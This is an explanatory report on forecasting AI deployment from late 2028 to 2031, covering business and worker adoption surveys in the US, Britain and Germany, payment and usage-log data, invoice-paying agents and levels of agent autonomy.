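# AI deployment over the next two to five years: use across economic sectors, agents that act for users, and synthetic audio and video

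## What is being forecast and how deployment is measured

AI deployment means putting an AI system into use for its intended users. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which combines one or more models with an interface, filters and links to other software. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Companies deploy systems to customers or to their own staff, and outsiders know much less about internal deployment.

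Three trends in AI deployment concern governments that plan for risks to society. First, AI is spreading across economic sectors. For example, programmers use coding assistants to write and debug functions. Second, AI agents have begun to act for people. Grant (2026) reported in July on a business purchase in which an agent from the payments company LianLian suggested suppliers, compared them, placed the order and paid, all within preset spending and approval limits. Third, software now generates realistic audio and video. A user can type a sentence into a program such as Veo 3 and get a short clip of an event that never happened.

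The forecast period runs from the end of 2028 to the end of 2031, which is two to five years from December 2026. That is a long time in this market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agent products as they stood at the end of 2025, and 24 of them were released or gained major agent features during 2024 and 2025. Products now in trial could plausibly be routine by 2028, and some of what people use in 2031 probably doesn't exist yet. Growth may not be steady, since adoption of new technologies often follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then level.

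### Chatbots, agents and generators

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, and it affects the world outside the conversation only when a person acts on its answer.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions through software tools, such as sending a message or making a payment. The model inside may be the same one that runs a chatbot. Developers surround it with code, which Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and lets it plan, act, look at the result and plan again. Researchers disagree about which systems count as agents. Staufer and colleagues used a working test for their index, including only products that could reliably make at least three tool calls without help, work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer as well as read them,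 and adapt to new tasks.

A single product is often both a chatbot and an agent. ChatGPT Agent, for example, works within an ordinary chat window, and Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not anticipate which request will trigger an action with real consequences. The overlap also makes agent use harder to count, because a survey question about whether people "use ChatGPT" combines both kinds of use.

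Audio and video generators produce synthetic media, meaning audio, images or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. Most definitions of harm concern two narrower classes. A deepfake shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do, and a voice clone is generated speech that imitates a particular person's voice. A generator does not act on its own, so its effects depend on who sees or hears the output and what they believe. However, an agent can use a generator as a tool.

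### Five things a forecast can be about

"AI agents will pay invoices by 2028" sounds like one prediction. It could be any of five, and they can come true many years apart:

- **Capability:** a model or system can do the task, at least under test conditions. Researchers measure this with benchmarks and trials.
- **Availability:** somebody sells or gives away a product that does it. Product documents and release notes are the evidence.
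- **Use:** people or firms have used it. The usual measure is an adoption rate, the share of a stated population that reports or shows use in a stated period.
- **Intensity of use:** how much the users use it, in hours, tasks or spending.
- **Dependence:** the users could no longer do the work at a bearable cost if the system stopped.

The list above extends a familiar idea from the study of innovation. *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk by Narayanan based on work with Sayash Kapoor, describes a path from capabilities to products, then to early adoption, and then to adaptation, when people change how they live and work around the technology. A review on the legal site Jotwell illustrates an earlier three-part version: creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan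 stresses the "big gap between models and products", but the later gaps matter at least as much for planning, so the list has separate entries for use, intensity and dependence.

Invoice payment shows how far apart the five can be. Agents had the capability, in a narrow form, by October 2026. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) covered a trial by the card network Visa and two billing companies, BILL and Billtrust. The buyer approves an invoice, and the agent then starts and completes the payment through the supplier's own web portal. The agent pays with tokenised credentials, which stand in for the real account details, and no person authenticates the payment, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). A pilot like this shows that an agent can make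 such payments, but not how often it would fail across thousands of untidy real invoices. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests and how useful or risky they turn out to be in practice.

The products on general sale do less. Microsoft's *Plan and prepare for Dynamics 365 Business Central* lists a Payables Agent as part of the company's 2026 business software. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* says the agent monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the figures, looks for the vendor in the company's records, suggests which accounts to charge and writes a draft. If it cannot identify the vendor with confidence, it stops and asks a human supervisor. The supervisor can tell it to create a new vendor record, but that record stays blocked until a person releases it, because finance departments usually telephone new vendors to confirm their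 bank details. According to the overview, the agent still lacks features such as anomaly detection and matching invoices to purchase orders. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* says the agent never posts an invoice to the books without explicit human approval.

Availability also comes in degrees. The finance software company Ramp already offers customers tools that code bills automatically and check for duplicates and fraud, while its tool for automating the invoice inbox is in beta and its tool for retrieving invoices from supplier portals is in early access. Sometimes access also depends on a third party. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) describes how Billtrust verifies BILL's agent before letting it into a supplier's portal, so a buyer could have a working agent and still be unable to use it there.

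The number of Business Central licences is a poor guide to how many people use its AI assistant, because every licence includes the assistant at no extra cost. Using the Payables Agent takes a further decision, because somebody has to activate it, connect a mailbox and set up billing. Surveys of what firms want don't measure use either, though they can give some indication of which uses will spread first. In a survey of small and mid-size businesses, PYMNTS found more interest in AI that keeps track of bills than in AI that pays them.

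An adoption rate doesn't measure how much a firm uses the agent after switching it on. A company that ran one invoice through the agent in March and a company that runs every invoice through it each count as one adopter. Microsoft charges for the agent's AI interactions, so its billing records would distinguish the two companies, but a yes-or-no survey question would not. The agent is also limited to 100 emails and 500 invoices a day, so a large company that adopted it enthusiastically might still handle most of its invoices another way.

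Dependence is the least visible of the five, and no standard statistic measures it. A company can come to depend on the invoice agent even though an administrator can disable it at any time. Microsoft advises customers to give the agent full ownership of the mailbox and to keep staff from opening it in their ordinary email program. Suppose that two years later the clerk who knew the account codes has left and nobody has replaced her. The company can then no longer pay its suppliers on time without the agent. Workers who keep their jobs can also lose skills. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny.

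So the sentence about 2028 was true of capability before the end of 2026, and it might still be false of dependence in 2031.

### Levels of autonomy

Two firms can use the same agent equally often but give it very different amounts of control. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person approving or correcting its steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes five levels, each named for the role left to the user. Its running example is an agent that helps research and write a report.

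| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries and summarises documents on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan. The user edits it, keeps some of the tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any point. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for advice and preferences. The user can comment or pause it but cannot take over. |
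| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for passwords, for obstacles it cannot get past and for sign-off on consequential steps. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers the finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else. |

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, and a weak one can run at level 5 on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency.

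Autonomy can therefore rise without any advance in AI. The preview release required every step in the invoice process, but Microsoft's overview marks some steps as ones it intends to make optional, and its FAQ says users can already skip the check on incoming email to save time. This makes forecasting to 2031 harder, because tests of capability, such as the time horizon (the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated rate of success), can track what models are able to do but not how many administrators have changed a setting.

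Real products fit the scale only roughly. The Payables Agent seems closest to level 4, although its supervisor can also edit the draft, which is more like level 2. In the Visa pilot, a person approves the invoice and the agent handles everything after that, so its level depends on whether the approval counts as part of the task. Staufer and colleagues had the same problem across their index. They placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5, but found that business platforms often change level. A person configures the agent step by step, and the finished agent then runs unattended whenever an email arrives or a database changes. An older ten-level scale for automation, described in VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents*, includes a level at which the computer gives the human a limited time to veto an action before going ahead, which would be a natural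 design for payments but is missing from the five-level scale.

The gap between levels 4 and 5 may also be smaller than it looks. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", in which users approve whatever appears on the screen. Their example is an agent that can earn money once its user clicks a button. Such an agent carries much the same risk as one that needs no click. To measure autonomy directly, they propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding human involvement one level at a time until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The agent's level is set by the least involvement it needs to reach that rate. This is expensive, with up to five rounds per agent, and it measures how much help an agent needs, which could be a good deal more than users in a busy office actually give.

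### Why planners need more than capability

Harm from ordinary errors depends roughly on how often people use a system, how often it fails and how much damage each failure can do. Capability mainly affects the failure rate. Suppose, for illustration, that an invoice agent gets one invoice in a thousand wrong. A company running it at Microsoft's limit of 500 a day would see about one bad invoice every two days, and ten thousand such companies would see 5,000 a day in total. If the agent may only write drafts, most of these errors would take a supervisor a few minutes to fix, provided the supervisor is still reading the drafts. Letting the same model also make payments would make the same errors more harmful, because the money would already have been sent.

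Staufer and colleagues contrast chatbots, which often cause harm when a person acts on their output, with agents, which can cause harm directly.

Dependence on the same few models adds a different kind of risk, because many users can fail together. Nearly all the agents in the index run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and Staufer and colleagues note that an outage, a price rise or a safety fault in one family could affect many products at once. This can happen even if each firm chose its vendor sensibly. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. On that definition, a model that hardly anyone uses poses almost no systemic risk, however capable it is. The European Union's AI Act instead uses the phrase for large-scale harm from the models themselves.

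For deliberate misuse, however, the share of the population that uses voice-cloning programs is a poor measure of the danger, because one person with such a program can telephone hundreds of families. Better measures are the number of people who receive the calls and what a voice is enough to unlock. A bank that accepts a familiar voice as proof of identity in effect permits access by synthetic audio, much as a finance department permits an agent to make payments.

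## Surveys of businesses and workers

Statistical offices, central banks and trade associations ask firms whether they use AI, and they get very different answers. Around the end of 2025, two surveys of American firms put the rate at 18% and 78%. Both measures are defensible. They differ because of who answered, how statisticians weighted large and small firms, and how much use respondents thought was enough to answer "yes".

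### The Census Bureau's two-week question

The largest of these surveys is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has included AI questions since September 2023. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses each year and splits them into six panels. It contacts one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks. The sample covers most American businesses that have employees, but leaves out farms, religious organisations and government offices, among others.

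The survey is voluntary, and most businesses don't answer it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) put the response rate at around 10% for the winter of 2025–26, when about 117,000 businesses responded. For an earlier period, *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) gives a somewhat higher average of 16% for the AI questions.

Because most firms in the sample don't respond, the Bureau gives extra weight to respondents that resemble the missing firms in state, sector and size. But it uses only three size classes, and the top one includes every business with 20 or more employees. A firm with 25 staff can therefore be used to represent one with 25,000, although AI use rises steeply with size across that range. Weighting also can't correct the results if, among otherwise similar firms, enthusiastic users of technology are more likely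 to answer an emailed survey. The published margins of error cover only random sampling error, so they leave out both problems.

Since November 2025 the main question has been whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. Because the question is yes-or-no, it doesn't measure how much a business uses AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that about 10 to 11% of respondents say they do not know.

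*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page on which the consultancy Kent Applied republishes the Census series, shows the national rate of AI use rising from 17.3% in the survey covering 3–16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the one covering 21 September–4 October 2026. The rate was 25.0% in the survey covering 19 October–1 November 2026.

Large firms use AI most, but the smallest are not the furthest behind. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys up to 4 October 2026:

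| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

A large company is more likely to report using AI in a survey because it has more departments where somebody might be using it. Allen points out that AI may matter less to such a company as a whole than to a firm of three people.

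AI use varies more by sector than by business size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of U.S. businesses used AI in the collection period ending 3 May 2026. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector (which includes software and publishing), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Health care and social assistance has stayed a little above the national rate, although Kent Applied notes that nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other ambulatory care.

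The Bureau excludes firms that operate in more than one sector from these sector rates, which probably removes many of the largest companies. Single surveys are also noisy. The health care rate fell from 21.6% to 18.6% and rose to 21.8% within four weeks in early 2026, which is probably too fast to reflect real changes in AI use.

### Two changes of wording

Until autumn 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", a narrow phrase chosen to capture substantial use and exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. The share of businesses answering yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). A government shutdown then interrupted the survey. When collection resumed on 17 November 2025, the Bureau asked instead whether a business had used AI in "any of its business functions".

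A change in the question's wording explains most of the near-doubling in adoption that appears over three months when the two series are joined. For example, a law firm that used a chatbot only for its job advertisements could truthfully have answered no in September and yes in November.

The change also distorted comparisons between sectors, because it raised reported use more in some than in others. Allen calculates that the reported rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A likely reason is that many manufacturers use AI in the office and not on the production line. A chart that spans November 2025 would show manufacturing catching up with professional services, even though actual use of AI may not have changed in either sector.

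Trends are more reliable when the survey question's wording stays the same, though short ones can still mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart, based on the old series, that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. Willison redrew it a year later. On the broader question, the share of firms with 250 or more employees using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October, so any decline did not last.

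The second change came on 19 October 2026. To comply with Executive Order 14434, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", adding in brackets that SI was the new name for AI. It also replaced technical examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with business uses, such as forecasting, pricing and customer service.

The national rate was 24.6% in the last survey before the newest wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the two surveys available since, so it shows no visible break. This is only weak evidence that the new wording left answers unchanged, because its two alterations could have opposite effects. Some owners may answer no because they don't consider their chatbot a super intelligence, while others may answer yes because they recognise their own pricing software in the new examples. In health care the rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6% and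 then rose to 25.3%, but these changes are within the sector's usual noise.

Each panel answers once every 12 weeks, so on the normal schedule all six will have received the new question by 10 January 2027. Until then, it seems reasonable to treat the national series as continuous but to be wary of changes in single sectors or size classes across October 2026. Anyone forecasting that "the Census rate" will reach some level by 2028 should specify which question they mean, since the Bureau has already asked three.

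### Counting firms and counting employees

The headline Census rates count each firm once. An employment-weighted rate weights each firm by its number of employees, and can differ widely from the headline rate.

In a hypothetical economy of three firms, a bakery has 4 employees, a builder has 16, and an insurer has 80. Only the insurer uses AI. The firm-weighted rate of AI use is 33%, because one firm in three uses it. The employment-weighted rate is 80%, because the insurer has 80 of the 100 employees. If the bakery were the only user instead, the firm-weighted rate would still be 33%, but the employment-weighted rate would be 4%.

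The real American economy resembles this one. According to Allen's figures, the 95% of firms with fewer than 50 employees provide about 27% of jobs, while firms with 250 or more employees, under 1% of the total, provide 56%. These large firms are also the heaviest users of AI. In the AI supplement, a longer set of AI questions that the Bureau added from November 2025 to February 2026, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. If both rates have grown in proportion since then, the employment-weighted rate was a little over 40% by October 2026.

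An employment-weighted rate measures the share of people who work somewhere that uses AI, not the share who use it themselves. All 80 of the insurer's employees count towards it even if only three people in marketing have ever opened the program. This rate is useful for estimating how many jobs AI might soon affect, while the firm-weighted rate is more useful to, say, a regulator working out how many businesses need guidance.

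### What American firms do with it

In the supplement, 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau listed. Sales and marketing was the most common at 52%, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. Bonney and colleagues found the least use in distribution, production and sourcing. The adoption rate among very large firms in information, professional services and finance was already 50% to 60%, roughly three times the national rate.

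The supplement also covered whether AI helps employees with their tasks or takes tasks over. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms use AI solely to help with tasks, and that 91% use it at least partly for that. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports lower figures from the same supplement. Among firms using AI, 44% said it enhanced work that an employee already does, 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it introduced a task nobody had been doing. Both sets of figures could be right if the higher percentages exclude firms that reported no effect on tasks. In that case, about half of the firms using AI had seen none of the three effects.

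At the start of 2026, only about 2% of all firms had replaced tasks with AI (10% of the 18% that used it). Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced a small number. The share that had replaced "a large number" rose from 2.4% in a similar supplement two years earlier to 7.1%, and the share that had replaced a moderate number rose from 13% to 22%. The Bureau broadened its main question between the two supplements, so the groups may not match exactly.

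Effects on the number of jobs were smaller still. Over the previous six months, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% saw no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier. Tabarrok takes this as good news so far, which seems fair, but most of these firms had barely started using AI. By his count, 64% of adopters had changed nothing about the business in order to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in it, were more likely to report job cuts. This is a correlation, and such firms differ in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that the share reporting cuts will stay at 2% as use broadens.

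### Britain, Germany and the view from the executive floor

British and German officials report higher rates than the Census Bureau. The British government's second AI adoption survey, published on 29 October 2026, draws on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that adoption doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, and reached 45% in real estate. The interviews took place between 7 January and 21 April, when the American rate was between 17% and 20%. Some of that gap may be real, but some probably reflects the method, since an interviewer can explain what counts as AI better than a web form can.

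In Germany, 37% of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2026, up from 26% in 2025, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) from Destatis, the federal statistical office. Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026) reports the official rates as 73% for large firms and 33% for small ones. Excluding the smallest businesses would usually raise a country's rate, but it explains little of the difference between Germany's 37% and America's 25%, because American firms with one to four employees use AI about as often as those with 20 to 49.

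Survey results differ even within Germany. *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), a release from the technology trade association Bitkom, put the rate at 57% in September, nearly three times the level two years earlier. The survey covered firms with 20 or more employees, according to dpa-AFX's *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026). This higher minimum firm size can explain part of the 20-point gap with the official rate, but probably not all of it, because most firms with more than 20 employees are still fairly small, and the official rate for small firms is 33%. Nine in ten of the firms Bitkom surveyed said they were only at the beginning with AI.

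Reported rates of AI use are higher still in surveys of executives. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, with the help of central banks. They found that 69% of firms used AI, most often to generate text. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

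The 78% at the start of this section also comes from executives. It is an employment-weighted estimate for November 2025 from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty. Allen compares it with the Census Bureau's 18% and suggests that the biggest cause of such differences is the mix of firm sizes and the unit being counted. The supplement, published three weeks after Allen's note, makes that explanation look incomplete. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the 18% to 32%, which still leaves 46 points of the original 60-point gap.

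Allen's other suggestions must then explain more of the difference. Census respondents may still think the question is about serious use, as it was until 2025, whereas executives may count any use. The person who answers the Bureau's email may not know whether colleagues in other departments use AI. Senior leaders may also feel some pressure to report that their company uses AI. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. The Census rate is most likely too low as a measure of any use, but roughly right for use that a firm's own staff would notice.

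*Enterprise AI Adoption*, a set of online notes, quotes a higher figure still from the AI Index 2026, which put organisational adoption at 88%, up from 78% in 2024. The same notes report that deployment of AI agents remained in single digits across nearly all business functions. The agent figure is second-hand, but the contrast is plausible because an organisation needs only one use of AI to count in the 88%, and handing work to an agent takes much more. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that, based on payment records, more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026.

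| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | Use in any function in two weeks | Oct–Nov 2026 | 25% of firms |
| US Census Bureau, supplement | The same | The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| UK government | UK businesses, by telephone | Use of AI | Jan–Apr 2026 | 32% of firms |
| Destatis | German firms with 10 or more employees | Use of AI technologies | 2026 | 37% of firms |
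| Bitkom | German firms with 20 or more employees | Use of AI | Published Sept 2026 | 57% of firms |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives in four countries | Current use of AI | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 69% of firms |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior US executives | Use of AI, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 | 78% |

The surveys agree much more on the direction of change in AI use than on its level. Over roughly a year, the American rate and the official German rate each rose by about two fifths, while the British rate doubled. A survey that repeats its question tends to keep the same biases, so the growth it measures is usually more reliable than any single reading. For a forecast to 2028 or 2031, it is probably best to follow a single series.

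### What workers report

Surveys of workers can capture AI use that their managers don't see. The Real-Time Population Survey has covered American adults' use of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, every quarter since August 2024. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), the share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% then to 41% in November 2025. The share of adults who use it outside work rose from 36% to 50%.

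The 41% includes both daily and occasional users. About 35% of workers had used generative AI for work at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. Daily use grew by roughly a third in a year, about the same pace as overall use, so the growth does not seem to have come only from occasional users. Other surveys also find light use. Allen cites a Gallup survey from mid-2025 in which 8% of workers used AI daily. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, 35% of respondents used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for between one and five hours.

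Finance and professional services had the highest shares of workers who used AI, at 63% and 62%. Use grew fastest in manufacturing, by 14.5 percentage points in a year. The industry ranking matches the Census results, which is reassuring because the two surveys had different respondents and different questions.

The levels of use are harder to reconcile. In the Census supplement, 23% of firms said that their workers used AI in work tasks, and those firms employ 41% of the workforce the survey covers. Yet in the Real-Time Population Survey, about 35% of all workers had used generative AI at work in the past week. For both to be right, roughly six in seven employees at those firms would have to be weekly users, including those in jobs such as cleaning and driving. The populations differ somewhat, because the household survey also covers government staff and the self-employed, but more likely,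 many people who answer for their firms don't know how much their colleagues use AI. Bonney and colleagues do find firms where workers use AI that the business hasn't formally adopted.

Such unofficial use matters for risk planning because a firm can't set rules for tools it doesn't know about. Allen doubts that unofficial use still explains much of the difference between surveys, given how many executives report that their firms use AI. That argument works for the executive surveys but is less convincing for the Census Bureau's, where the reported rate is much lower.

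### What firms expect by the end of 2028

Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives about the next three years, to about the end of 2028, when the forecast period starts. The executives expected a small rise in adoption, from 69% of firms to 75%, and much larger effects from it. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% over the three years, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Productivity here means sales per employee, so the three figures are consistent. If it held across all four countries, the cut in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs. American executives expected a larger productivity gain, of 2.25%.

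The argument for surveying executives is that knowledge about how firms could use AI is spread across many people. No forecaster understands every industry, but a finance director knows which of the firm's tasks AI could do and what the budget allows. The average of thousands of such answers might be more accurate than a single expert's view of the whole economy.

There are several reasons to doubt these predictions. The executives expected a change from their own experience, since more than 90% had seen no effect on employment in the previous three years and 89% had seen none on productivity. Most of them also used AI only lightly, so their knowledge of what it can do may be out of date. And an executive asked about one firm has no reason to count the jobs that new competitors might create or destroy elsewhere.

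Firms' short-term forecasts of their AI use were accurate in early 2025 but too low the next year. At the start of 2025, about 9% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual rate matched that by the end of June. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share expecting to use AI within six months never exceeded 23%, but the actual rate reached 24.6% by early October. If executives underestimated the growth of 2026 in the same way, their forecasts for the end of 2028 are more likely to be too low than too high, at least for adoption. Effects on jobs are less certain. American employees who answered the same questions as executives expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, while executives expected it to reduce employment.

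## Payment records and usage logs

Payment records and the logs that AI companies keep of their own products don't depend on what a survey respondent knows or counts as AI. Both leave out a good deal, but their gaps are mostly different from those in surveys.

### How a card payment becomes an adoption rate

Ramp sells corporate cards and a bill-payment service, which gives it the transactions of more than 85,000 American businesses. To build its AI Index, Ramp runs software over the receipts and bills that customers upload, and identifies AI purchases from the merchant's name and the line items. A business counts as an adopter in any month it paid anything for an AI product.

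By this measure, 55.9% of the businesses in the sample had adopted AI in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier. Kharazian (2026) reported 56.8% for October in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

The information sector led in September with 79.9%, followed by finance and insurance (73.7%), manufacturing (60.9%), retail (49.9%), construction (43.2%), health care (42.5%) and accommodation and food (33.0%). Information and finance are also the top two sectors in the Census survey. The two sources differ on health care, which is slightly above the national rate in the Census data and well below it in Ramp's. One possible reason is that clinics get much of their AI inside medical software, which wouldn't appear on a bill as an AI purchase.

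Ramp's overall rate is more than twice the Census rate of about 25%. Ramp argues that surveys undercount, and the evidence on workers' unofficial use supports that. But Ramp's customers are also unusual. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) gives a March rate of 80% for venture-backed firms, compared with 50.4% for all customers. Firms that choose a young financial technology company to run their cards are probably keener than average on new software. The FRED Blog describes the September figure as a share of "all businesses", which is too broad.

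The index also misses some AI use by Ramp's own customers because it leaves out free tools and employees' personal accounts. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* adds that the index probably undercounts firms that get Google's Gemini models free within Google Workspace. The AI assistant in Microsoft's Business Central, which comes with every licence, would be just as hard to find in payment records. So the share of Ramp's customers that use AI is probably higher than 55.9%, although that figure is probably too high for American businesses in general.

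The bank JPMorganChase has a similar record for small businesses, which also misses free, embedded and custom-built AI. It calls firms that have ever paid for AI "adopters" and firms that paid in a given period "users". The distinction matters for forecasts because the adopter count includes firms that have since cancelled. Ramp's "adopters" are users in JPMorganChase's sense, so Ramp's rate can fall when firms cancel. JPMorganChase also found that 10% of the small firms in its 2025 cohort were paying for AI within six months, much faster than older cohorts. Adoption can therefore rise as new firms replace old ones, even if existing firms don't change their habits.

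### How much firms spend

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) announced in June that the company would shift its attention from adoption to intensity of use, because the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's own index is far below 100%, but the shift is useful because the spending figures show how little one can learn from the adoption rate.

In October 2026 the median firm that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee per month, according to Kharazian. The top 10% of firms spent a median of $801, and the top 1% about $10,200. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service and support made up 13.3%,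 up from 0.8% in June. This increase is the clearest sign in these records that heavy use is spreading beyond programmers.

Spending is a poor guide to growth in use when prices are falling. AI companies bill by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, firms that track their tokens through Ramp increased token spending by 8.9% and token volume by 37.1%. A forecast that measured use by revenue would have missed most of that growth. Recent spending figures are also provisional. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the July figure for the top 1% of firms rose from about $7,400 to $8,000 after late transactions arrived.

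Token records also provide an indirect test of autonomy. Agents that worked around the clock without people would use about 14% of each week's tokens on Sunday. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) found that Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

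The weekday pattern is better evidence that people start agents' work than that they supervise it. An employee can give an agent a job in the morning and ignore it until late afternoon, and all its tokens will still fall on a weekday. An AI customer service agent could work entirely alone and still use fewer tokens on Sundays, because fewer customers write then. The figures do count against the idea that most business use already comes from software that runs day and night.

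### Logs of Claude conversations

Anthropic publishes statistics on the use of its Claude models in the Anthropic Economic Index. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) samples conversations continuously, whereas earlier editions each used a single week. It covers the chat product, the agent products Cowork and Claude Code, and the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. The statistics count conversations, so one heavy user can count many times.

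The January *Anthropic Economic Index report* describes how Anthropic sorts conversations by having Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as what the purpose was, how difficult the task was and whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic then matches each task to the occupation that typically performs it, so a nurse who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula would count towards an office occupation. The resulting gap seems to be large for managers, who were 23% of respondents to Anthropic's user survey, while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Computer and mathematical work accounts for roughly 30% of use, against 4% of American jobs.

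In the chat and Cowork logs, about 35% of weekday conversations and nearly half of weekend ones were personal rather than for work. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. The user might give a single instruction, such as "translate this document", or follow it with small corrections. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the opposite category, augmentation, made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026, compared with 52% in November 2025. Slightly less than half of conversations were therefore automated in both months.

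Businesses that use the API delegate more. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of API use as automated. PPC Land says the share had fallen sharply by February 2026 but attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, so it is not evidence that firms are delegating less.

These shares may also miss changes caused by new products. For the June edition, Anthropic rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, and about two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model, so delegation could rise a lot by 2028 just because users move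 from chat to agents.

Usage logs end when the conversation does, so they can't show whether a user checked a translation before sending it to a client. Checking matters at least as much for risk as whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

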